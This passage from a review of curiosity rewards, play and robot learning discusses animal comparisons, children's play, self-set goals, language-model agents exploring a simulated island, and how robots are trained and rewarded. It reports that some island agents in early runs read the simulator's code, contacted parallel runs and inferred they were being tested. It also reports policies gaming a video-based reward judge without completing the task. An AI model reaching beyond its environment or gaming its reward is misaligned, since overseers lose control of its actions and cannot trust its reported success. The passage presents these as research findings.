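The proof also covers only what the agent sees while following the policy that earns the most reward, whereas the world model in the benchmark learns from everything the agent did on the way to that policy, including unsuccessful early attempts. For example, a robot that ends up in front of a television may have opened many cupboards first, and the world model would have learned from those too.

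The proof and the benchmark also define success differently. A policy fails in the proof if it misses anything another policy could have found out, whereas an agent loses points in the benchmark only if what it missed matters for the tasks the researchers chose. An agent rewarded for surprise could therefore score well despite large gaps in its knowledge. Even in Craftax, nobody knows how much of the missing 49% comes from poor exploration rather than a weak world model.

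The evidence so far suggests that noise accounts for much of the disagreement. When Joseph and colleagues put noisy TVs in small mazes, agents rewarded for prediction error almost stopped solving the mazes, and Mantiuk and colleagues' moving walls had a similar effect. Rerunning the same 24 rewards in Craftax with a noisy TV added would test this more directly. Houses have plenty of noise, such as televisions and windows onto the street, and a robot can break things there, so the proof is probably the better guide to the risks of rewarding a household robot for surprise.

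### Agents compared with fish and flies

Animals offer another standard, since they explore without being given a task. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of young zebrafish, which are transparent enough for a microscope to record activity across the whole brain. In the original experiment, a fish with its head held still saw a moving pattern that made it feel as if it were drifting backwards. Its attempts to swim did not affect the pattern. The fish gave up, rested, and later tried again.

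The researchers put a simulated fish in the same position and trained it with different intrinsic rewards. With prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement or learning progress, it eventually either swam all the time or stopped altogether. Only their own reward, 3M-Progress, produced steady switching like that of the real fish. It uses two world models. One learned from swimming freely and no longer changes, while the other learns from the present situation. If ε is the gap between their predictions, the reward is

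reward = |running average of ε − ε|

When the fish swims, the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't, so the gap between their predictions is large. When it rests, their predictions match. The fish is rewarded when the gap moves away from its recent average in either direction, so it gets more reward by alternating between swimming and resting. Because the old model never changes, the reward doesn't disappear as the new one improves.

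To compare the agent with the brain recordings, the researchers matched each recorded cell to the most similar unit in the artificial network. The match was nearly as close as the match between two fish. No other reward did well on both behaviour and brain activity. But much of the switching comes from the design. The researchers chose the absolute value to encourage periodic changes, added a penalty for effort, and trained the old model in a setting where an extrinsic reward taught the fish to hold its position and then rest. They also studied only one behaviour in a very restricted situation.

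A reward that matches the fish poorly may still be good for exploring. If nothing will change, an agent has nothing more to learn from trying to swim once it knows that swimming has no effect. Real fish live in changing conditions, so it makes sense for them to check again from time to time, as it would for a robot if someone rewired the lamp every night.

The same group reached a different ranking with fruit flies. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fly with 20 intrinsic rewards and compared it with nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. With nine of the rewards, the simulated fly never turned or turned only one way. DIAYN, the reward for distinguishable skills, gave the best overall match. A simple classifier predicted the direction of a real fly's turn correctly 66.5% of the time from brain activity 8 to 15 seconds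 before the turn, and 60.5% of the time from movements alone. For DIAYN the figures were 82.1% and 74.7%, higher than for the real flies but in about the same ratio.

In the 24-reward benchmark, rewards for control and skills were the weakest family with images, and in Viteri and colleagues' proof the best DIAYN policies miss the hidden bit at least half the time. Neither test measures how much an agent's skills differ from one another, which is why DIAYN matched the flies. Individual flies have lasting habits, with some turning mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's skills differed in a similar way. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one strategy while the population as a whole covers more ground. This could work well for a species, but a household with a single robot would get only one strategy.

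## Play and self-set goals

Every reward described so far is a fixed formula based on surprise, information or control. A child on a kitchen floor doesn't seem to follow one. She tries to fit a lid on a pan, then wears the lid as a hat, then rolls it across the floor, dropping each plan well before she has got all she could out of it. In casual exploration, an agent has no assigned task and takes up and drops goals freely, as this child does. The closest thing to a theory of it is the literature on play.

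### The criteria of play

The historian Johan Huizinga wrote in 1938 that play has its own boundaries and fixed rules, which players adopt freely and then treat as binding. The philosopher Bernard Suits wrote in 1978 that playing a game means voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball to the hole when they could carry it there. Gordon Burghardt, who studies play in animals, gave five criteria for play in 2005, including that the animal repeats the behaviour in a similar but not rigid form.

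Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, take four signs of play from these and other writers:

- The player makes up rules or challenges that nobody required.
- The player comes back to an activity and varies it.
- The player treats objects as something they are not, as in make-believe.
- The player pursues the activity for its own sake, with goals held lightly.

An observer can look for all four without knowing whether the player is having fun.

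Lightly held goals are hard to capture in a reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for finishing a tower, which needs two more steps, and 1 point for finishing a bridge, which needs ten. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finishing the tower and then building the bridge is worth 0.90 + 0.31 = 1.21. Building the bridge first and then finishing the tower is worth 0.39 + 0.31 = 0.70, so a robot that maximises this reward always finishes the tower first. A child, by contrast, may leave the tower one block short because she has just thought of a bridge, and she may never come back to it.

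Unnecessary rules are just as hard to reward. A robot that hops on one foot between blocks finishes its tower later and receives less reward. A reward for learning facts may favor hopping the first few times, but it gives the robot no reason to keep following the rule after that.

A suitable reward may still exist. Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward can express any consistent preferences over whole histories, which could include a preference for a varied afternoon. But the designer would have to decide how much each game is worth, and when it stops being worth playing, before knowing which games the robot will invent. Rewarding the robot just for changing goals would be worse, since the robot could start a new tower at every step and finish none.

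### What children do when they play

Some of children's play looks like a search for information. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed 64 preschoolers a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up, and the other a straw puppet. In one group of 16, the child and the experimenter always pressed their levers at the same moment, so the child couldn't tell which lever did what. The other three groups also saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever and left the child to play with both boxes for a minute.

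Children who had seen each lever work on its own mostly preferred the new box or divided their time about equally between the two boxes. Children who had only seen the levers pressed together played longer with the old box, whereas a reward for novelty would have favored the new one. Of the 16 children who had only seen the levers pressed together, 12 (75%) pressed each lever on its own, which was enough to find out what each one did. But between 31% and 50% of the children in the other groups did the same, although they already knew what each lever did, so the 75% figure should be read with caution. Schulz and Bonawitz also didn't test whether the children learned anything from their own presses.

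Other parts of play look wasteful. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave 38 four- and five-year-olds two tasks. One was to fetch a pencil, either from a cup on a low desk or from a wall where some pencils hung out of reach. The other was to fetch a box of stickers from the middle of a carpet, with a winding path of dots leading to it. Each child did one task to help the experimenter and the other as a game. When helping, 82% took the easy option, but when playing, 66% made the task harder by stretching or jumping for a pencil on the wall, following the winding path, or hopping.

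Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational, because the children act efficiently within a rule that makes fetching the pencil or stickers less efficient. All 13 who went for a wall pencil in play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers stayed on the path. One child went round five times, at one point taking the stickers out and putting them back before another lap.

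A further experiment had children look for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve. A similar task used buttons, one of which played music. Opening the single drawer gives 1 bit of information, while opening one of the twelve gives only about 0.25 bits. When four- and five-year-olds needed the ball for a toy ramp or the button for a dancing puppet, about three quarters began with the smaller set. When the game was hide-and-seek, 60% chose the larger set in the first experiment and 75% in a replication, although most knew that the smaller set was easier.

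Chu and Schulz conclude that neither extrinsic rewards nor intrinsic rewards tied to learning adequately explain human play. The drawers in the hide-and-seek game are weak evidence for this. When the experimenter asked which drawers the child wanted to play with, the child could have thought the ball would be hidden in one of the drawers she chose. Choosing one drawer would then leave nothing to find out, while choosing twelve would leave log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, so a reward for information gain would also favour twelve. The stickers are better evidence because they were in plain view, and a child learned nothing about where they were by walking round them five times.

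Another difficulty is that the experimenter explicitly invited the children to play, so they may have been showing what they thought a game should be. *Explore, Exploit, Create* describes a freer setting, where 140 adults and 19 children aged 3 to 8 invented many different goals and put effort into reaching them with no external reward.

It isn't obvious why people find this rewarding. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even a foolish goal helps people think, because it gives them something to test their plans against. A child who wants to cross the room without touching the floor has to work out which cushions will hold her and how far apart they can be. The goal is useless, but it may lead her to useful ideas. This might explain why play is useful in the long run, but the experiments on pencils and stickers don't test it.

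### Agents that choose their own goals

Engineers have built agents that set goals for themselves, which researchers call autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair. One part is a compact description z, such as a target position or a sentence. The other is an achievement function, which measures how close the agent is to the goal. A common choice is

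reward = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise

where φ(s) is a list of features of the current situation, D is a distance and ε is how close counts as success. The policy receives the description as well as the situation, so a single network can learn to pursue many goals. The agent repeats the following loop:

1. It observes the situation and a goal sampler picks a goal.
2. It acts with that goal in view and stores what happened.
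3. The program goes back over stored experience and relabels some of it with other goals.
4. The achievement function scores each piece of experience against its goal, and the policy learns from the scores.
5. In more advanced versions, the program also updates the goal descriptions, the achievement function and the sampler.

The relabelling in step 3 makes practice efficient. Suppose the robot in the room aims for light, sets the switch and gets darkness. It has failed at its goal, but the program can also store the attempt as a success at "dark", so the robot learns something about both goals.

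The sampler matters just as much. If the box holds a bell, a sampler that picks goals at random from the robot's eight possible observations will pick one of the screen's four patterns half the time, and the robot succeeds at those one time in four however long it practises. Many designers therefore favour goals on which the agent is improving. This is learning progress again, measured on success instead of prediction. Such a sampler stops picking the screen's patterns because the robot does not improve on them, and it stops picking the lamp once the robot has mastered it.

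The agent sets its own goals, but the designer still decides what makes a goal worth choosing. Colas and colleagues list four things that a fully autotelic agent would learn: how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to choose, and how to tell when it has achieved one. The simplest agents learn only which goals to choose. DIAYN also fits this scheme, with the skill number as the goal and the discriminator as the achievement function, but its objective was also written by the designer.

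*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which a real humanoid robot set its own goals instead of being given a target. The experiment used goal spaces of several hundred dimensions and included some distracting objects. The skills the robot learned helped it learn harder ones, including using one tool to operate another.

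Agents are further from achieving make-believe. An agent with fixed features can aim to put a ring on a platform, but it cannot decide to treat the ring as a basketball hoop. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that the current goal should determine which experiences the agent treats as the same state. Under this proposal, a ring could be a hoop in one game and a necklace in the next, but a person or a system would still have to invent the games.

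### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues tried an agent that already knew about basketball. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on an island. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest of them called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours, and received no images. It could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The instructions didn't mention that a hard enough impact of the rock produced new cubes.

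Thirteen agents each ran for thirty hours with no task, score or reward. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the model stopped, a program asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program cleared the model's conversation and reset the island. The agent's files stayed, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, some by using the rock as a step. One arranged eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. A third laid out a clock face and, at 16:00 real time, stood at the four o'clock position as the hour hand. The agents also played basketball and bowling, and sometimes did nothing except answer the automatic message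 with a single dot.

One episode suggests that a self-set goal can guide what an agent does. An agent juggling two cubes recorded fifty successful catches of each in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down, so it must have been grabbing most of the cubes just after letting go. Although nobody was checking, it cancelled the record, waited longer before catching, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

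### What the agents had learned

To test whether any of this was useful, Cloos and colleagues gave the thirteen agents four tasks they had not known about. Each agent had an hour per task on a fresh island. Thirteen otherwise identical agents with empty notes did the same.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | With empty notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
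| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so building a third requires the trick with the rock. Almost all the experienced agents had found this trick while playing.

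The agents' knowledge was in their notes, since the language model's weights never changed. Cloos and colleagues tested this by deleting every mention of one technique from an agent's notes and rerunning the agent five times on each task. Without its notes on the rock, one agent went from six towers to two on average, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change. The test covers only three selected agents, but it shows what an agent has learned more cleanly than most experiments with neural networks can.

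Notes can also be wrong. One of the weakest tower builders had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this note, its towers became significantly taller. Another agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by about two centimetres and that climbing was a dead end. In thirty hours it never got onto a raised platform, although the other agents repeatedly jumped onto them. An agent that holds a false belief like this stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

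The most striking discovery was one that the designers didn't know was possible. A block thrown straight up at full speed from the ground falls short of the top of the Spire. One agent threw a block during a jump, expected it to reach a height of about 26, and measured 32.24. It guessed that the block had inherited some of its body's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should go lower than one made standing still, and it did, reaching 16.27 against 19.55. The simulator's code agrees:

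velocity of block = throw speed × direction + 6 × up + 0.35 × velocity of body

Six of the thirteen agents worked this out. The designers hadn't known about the last term because another AI coding assistant, Codex, had added it when turning their description of the world into code. One agent took 60 seconds to get a block up there when it had the technique in its notes, and 19 minutes after the researchers deleted the technique from them. The deletion also made the agent better at piling objects on the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

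The agents were less careful about explanations than about measurements. One decided that the ring flew farther because its shape was aerodynamic, but the island has no air resistance, and the agent's measurements weren't comparable.

### Where the urge to explore came from

The agents may have explored because their instructions encouraged it. One of their files described the agent, called Eko, as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This only partly answers the objection, because these agents still received the message to carry on and the template for the knowledge file. The template included instructions to mark hypotheses and note what would refute them, which roughly describes how to experiment.

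The hourly resets also helped. Without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the thirty hours of steady exploring were partly due to the program that reset them.

The evidence that this behaviour is play is weaker than the evidence for learning. A language model read the records and found 682 episodes of play in 23 runs, ten of which used other companies' models. It could count an episode as play solely because the agent had set itself a new goal, and almost any sustained activity without an assigned task involves such a goal. In a separate comparison of three Claude models, the judge was also a Claude model, although it didn't know which model it was rating. Colas and colleagues had argued that people should judge open-ended agents, since the aim is behaviour that people find interesting. The four later tasks provide stronger evidence because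 they don't depend on a judge.

Thirty hours of play produced better results than no experience at all, which is what the comparison agents had, but thirty hours of practising set exercises or seeking information gain might have worked better still. The island also lacked most of the difficulties of exploring with a real body. Falling into the sea returned the agent to its starting point, nothing stayed broken for more than an hour, and the agent read exact coordinates where a robot would have a blurred camera image.

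These agents still explored at length with no reward for doing so. The tendency must have come from the model itself, and comparisons with other models support this. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, took up a much narrower range of activities on the same island with the same instructions. Only one of the GPT agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or tidying their files. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign of play as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

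The agents' play most likely comes from human writing. Belikov points out that nature defines no reward function for living things, so evolution must have given them some kind of intrinsic preferences. People with those preferences wrote the text that language models learn from. That text is full of characters who get bored, set themselves pointless challenges and check whether a trick really worked. A model trained to continue it could learn to explore without anyone specifying a reward for exploring, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned a procedure for experimenting from recordings. This would also explain why the agents drew constellations and played basketball.

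The experiment doesn't prove this. After these models learn from text, companies train them further, often with rewards for finishing tasks, and that stage may account for the persistence and the careful notes. Cloos and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism. Testing one model on the same island at different stages of its training would help to separate the two explanations.

If the explanation is right, an agent like this in the room with the lamp, the screen and the box would probably set the switch, shake the box, write down both results and lose interest in the screen, because a person would. It would have no reward for surprise to keep it watching. But nobody could prove that it would stop, since proofs about rewards apply to agents that maximise a reward somebody has written down. To make the agent explore more or less, a designer would have to change the training data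 or the prompt and see what happened.

Inherited curiosity can also lead agents to explore outside the world the designer intended. In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined the island. Others found parallel runs and began interacting with them, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started taking notes on what it was testing.

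## How robots are rewarded in practice

The robots that now fold laundry and assemble boxes first learned by copying people. They then practised with a reward for finishing a task that a person had chosen, but without a curiosity reward. A robot that starts this way already does roughly the right thing, so it rarely has to discover how to do a task from scratch.

### Copying people, then practising

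People supply the first examples by teleoperation, steering the robot through a task with hand controls. As Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, a computer records the camera images and the robot's state, and training adjusts a model until the movements it predicts match the operator's. These recordings suit the robot well because its own body made the movements, but they are expensive because collecting them takes a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful.

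The model is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A model trained only to copy operators is unreliable, because a small error can put the robot in a position that no operator got into, where it is likely to make a bigger error. Operators therefore watch the robot, take over when it is about to fail, and add their corrections to the training data.

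*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which tested fleets of up to 96 robots on five tasks, shows roughly how much each stage adds. Copying alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%. Corrections raised it to 81.0%, and practice without further demonstrations or corrections then raised it to 97.3%.

### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

The company Physical Intelligence has described its version of this recipe in detail. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The robot then attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The program turns that one label into a reward for every step:

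r = 0 at the last step of a successful attempt

r = −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number

r = −1 at every other step

With a penalty of 1 per step, a robot earns more for a quick success than for a slow one. Without that penalty, Sutton and Barto's maze robot earned the same reward however long it took to get out.

A label for a ten-minute attempt doesn't show which movements helped. To work this out, Amin and colleagues train a second network, the value function V, to predict the reward still to come from what the cameras show. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left until success. The advantage of a movement compares the forecasts before and after it:

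A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(before them)

Suppose each time step lasts one second, and the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 60 seconds. If, five seconds later, it predicts another 50 seconds, the advantage is −5 − 50 + 60 = 5, because the robot is five seconds ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those five seconds and the prediction rises to 90 seconds, the advantage is −5 − 90 + 60 = −35.

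The program then labels each recorded movement "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It always labels operators' corrections positive. The policy learns to predict movements given the label. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it copies the better parts of its experience. Failed attempts are still useful for training because the policy learns to associate their mistakes with the negative label.

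Practice on the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. In a narrower test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

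The improvement wasn't always steady. In box assembly, each round combined 600 attempts without help and 360 that an operator could correct. Output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also tested its own version of the method on packing a phone. That version succeeded 75.0% of the time, slightly less often than the policy it started from, which succeeded 79.2% of the time. It ran only one round of training, so it may have stopped too early.

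*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, but π∗0.6 is the better example of learning from reward. Its designers describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot finds new solutions only through randomness in its policy or when a person steps in. They consider this reasonable if the policy learned by imitation is already sensible. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene.

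### Judging success from video

A person who watches every attempt is a reliable judge but an expensive one. For a single task, a sensor is cheaper, such as a contact switch that detects when a drawer is closed. But each new task needs its own sensor, and no simple switch can detect a neatly folded shirt. Many researchers therefore want to compute the reward from video using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

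*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 clips of 14 kinds of robot. Each model received the instruction and the clip, and scored the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, by 0.91. The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, did best at 0.67. Accuracy depended heavily on the robot and the scene. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of clips and 1.37 on another.

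They then let a real robot arm practise two tasks with rewards from different judges and measured its success rate over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The figures are rough because there were so few trials, but the robot trained on the better judge's scores clearly performed better. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on its scores.

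One difficulty is that most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a judge trained on them has few examples of failure. Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For instance, a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) uses real failures instead, with 124,354 recordings from 85 tasks. Its reward model predicts what went wrong as well as whether the robot finished, and policies trained on that reward did better on five tasks than policies rewarded only for completion.

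Other benchmarks test whether a judge can tell success from failure. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) with a familiar type of robot. In unfamiliar laboratories it reached 78.2%, slightly below the same model without the robot training. GPT-6 Astra, a newer general model from OpenAI, scored 93.3% on the familiar robot using only four images per attempt. In a third test set, a person labelled 200 public clips and found 65 ambiguous, so better judges can't remove all the uncertainty.

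The type of error also matters. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. It accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 34% of the successes. If a beginner robot succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, a judge with these error rates would reward about 3 of the 5 successes and 10 of the 95 failures, so roughly three quarters of its rewards would go to failures. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the same judge would reward about 53 successes and 2 failures. Such a judge can help a competent robot improve but would mostly mislead a beginner.

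Training can make this worse, because the policy repeats whatever earned a reward. If the judge scores a gripper hovering in front of a cup as if it were holding the cup, the robot may learn to hover. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports such a case. A policy practised fitting a nut, with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. A judge that is accurate on recorded clips can therefore become less accurate once a policy starts training on its scores.

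### Practising what the robot can't yet do

The recipe also requires choosing what the robot practises next. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program called FIND to make this choice. Their robot arm worked at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. It had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. Nobody reset the table between attempts, so each attempt began with the objects where the last one had left them.

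FIND repeats the following steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the table and picks out the tasks that are currently possible.
2. The program chooses one of them at random, favouring those at which the robot has recently done badly.
3. The robot attempts it.
4. The vision-language model compares pictures from before and after, and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
5. The result updates both the policy and the robot's record on that task.

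If p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at a task, the task's weight in step 2 is

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where ε is a small minimum that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. If the robot could currently attempt three tasks with success rates of 90%, 50% and 0%, it would choose them about 6%, 31% and 63% of the time.

This rule rewards failure rather than improvement, so an impossible task would get the most practice as long as it stayed on the list. The goal samplers based on learning progress in the previous section would drop such a task. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by listing only tasks the robot can already do some of the time. They also keep the original model fixed and train a small network to correct its movements. The small network acts only when a third network predicts that the correction will help.

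Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to rescue it 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. In 21 of those rescues, the robot had dropped an object in a position it couldn't deal with.

In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge, assessed all 100 pairs of pictures correctly. That is much better than the results in the larger benchmarks, probably because the table, viewpoint and eight tasks never changed. At the end of training, the model's running estimate of the robot's success rate was 70.4%, close to the human judges' figure, so the robot had apparently not learned to exploit errors in the model's judgments.

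Unlike FIND, whose tasks were written by people, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) can learn without a human-written task list. It is an agent that plays in three-dimensional virtual worlds. The company's Gemini model invents the tasks and computes the rewards, and the agent has learned new skills this way in worlds it had not seen before. The designers hope to extend the approach to physical robots, but virtual worlds suit it better for now because a badly chosen task there causes no physical damage. Using one model for both jobs also carries a risk. If Gemini can't recognize success at a task, the agent will get no reward for succeeding, however often Gemini proposes that task.

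### Ninety-six robots in one day

A robot practicing alone may also fail in the same way for hours without ever finding the solution. *Learning from Fleet Experience* addresses this by letting the robot copy a solution that another robot has already found. All the robots in the study ran the same policy on the same task, and operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

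The program keeps the recordings of successful attempts. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searches the successes for moments when the camera images and joint positions were most similar. It typically picks the ten best matches, adds a second on either side of each, and makes these stretches appear more often in training. It never uses the failed movements as examples to copy. Every robot later receives the updated policy.

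Two robots that had taken no part in training then tested each policy, with 120 trials per task.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and put a phone in its place | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screw together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
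| Pack a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Choosing which successes to copy made a large difference. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached 86.7%, while giving all successes equal weight led to 64.2%, worse than before practice. Practice with only eight robots made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools, possibly because the smaller fleet hadn't collected enough varied successes. Because each robot practised for the same length of time, a larger fleet also collected more data, so the study doesn't separate the effect of more robots from that of more practice.

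The program doesn't reward novelty. It copies movements that led to success somewhere in the fleet, so the fleet can't learn a better way to pack a phone unless one of the robots happens to find it. This suits a factory where robots pack the same box thousands of times, but it would suit a robot in an unfamiliar house much less, because that robot may encounter a kind of latch that no other robot has opened.

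### What practice costs a physical robot

The run with 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for the operators' lunch, giving about 660 robot-hours on a single task. On average, one of the robots broke down or lost its connection every 22 minutes, but the lost time came to only 1.3% of the total because the others kept working. A household with one robot would lose all of its practice time during a fault.

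Resets also remain a problem. The fleet's operators reset the scenes by hand, and FIND's robot needed fewer resets only because each of its tasks undoes another. Many household tasks can't be undone this way. A robot can practise opening and closing a drawer repeatedly, but after it cracks an egg, someone has to bring another. Fang and colleagues point out that a robot able to reset the scene after any failure would already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn.

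Long training can also make a neural network worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. They call this loss of plasticity (unrelated to Abel and colleagues' measure of the same name). A fuller version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2024. A robot that learns by trial and error is especially prone to this loss because its data change whenever its policy does.

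Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random starting values while the rest of the network trains. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that offers several other explanations, such as dormant units and changes in the curvature of the error that training minimizes. Other proposed remedies include adding capacity to the network and pulling its weights back towards their starting values.

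The systems described above mostly avoid the problem by not learning in one continuous stream. Amin and colleagues return to the original model in each round and retrain it on all the data for the task, which they found useful for preventing drift. FIND never changes the original model. Neither group has shown that a network can keep learning for years, as a household robot would have to.

### Curiosity on real robots

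Curiosity rewards have worked on physical robots, but mostly in small research projects. Besides the Sony robot dog and the humanoid that learned to use tools, a well-known example is ALAN, which Russell Mendonca, Shikhar Bahl and Deepak Pathak built in 2023. It explored toy kitchens and was rewarded for moving objects and for trying actions whose effects it could not yet predict. Mendonca later wrote a doctoral thesis at CMU on whether robots can keep improving by learning to collect their own data. Other researchers have used skill discovery on a real four-legged robot, which found a variety of gaits and could use them to keep walking when damaged.

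Most recent work on curiosity still takes place in simulation. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), simulated robots explored to learn the meaning of commands such as "push red cube". In *Learning to See through Action*, a simulated arm earned a curiosity reward that also took account of how things move. After ten million steps with a small memory, its vision model's error was 15.3% lower than with a reward based on images alone. A real arm taking ten steps a second would need more than eleven days of nonstop practice to complete as many steps.

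*Venture* (2026) comes closest to adding curiosity to the current recipe, again in simulation. It gives a vision-language-action model the reward

r′ = r + β · max(z, 0)

where r is the task reward and z measures how novel a situation is compared with the recent past. The designers set β so that an attempt earns on average a tenth as much from novelty as from one success. Otherwise, they warn, a robot might drop an object just because it had not done so before.

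The balance between the novelty and success rewards is easy to upset. In later rounds, the projected novelty reward was only 4% to 5% of the reward for a success. But if the running average behind z had started from a standard default instead of the designers' chosen values, the novelty reward would have been 2.3 to 2.9 times the success reward from the fifth round on, giving the robot an incentive to neglect its task.

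A lack of exploration already limits what robots can do. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested three models controlling robots and found that in roughly half of all failures, a necessary object never reached its place. In about a quarter of all failures, the object was still inside a drawer, box or other container that the robot had never opened. The robots gave up looking too soon, or acted before they had seen enough. Opening containers was not the main difficulty, since in two of the tasks the robots managed to open 75% to 90% of the relevant containers they tried.

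A robot may learn to search for hidden objects without a curiosity reward. If its task requires an object, the task's own reward already favours looking in a drawer for it, provided that training includes enough cases where the object is hidden. A robot trained mainly on demonstrations may rarely see anyone search, for example if the cook it watches reaches straight for the salt.

Current practice focuses on failures rather than surprises. *Mulligan* (2026) found that a policy can be nearly perfect from most starting positions, with almost all of its failures coming from a small region. Its method therefore starts the robot again from the exact positions where it failed, as well as from new ones. Like FIND, this method requires a task and a definition of failure, so it can't determine where a robot without a task should begin.

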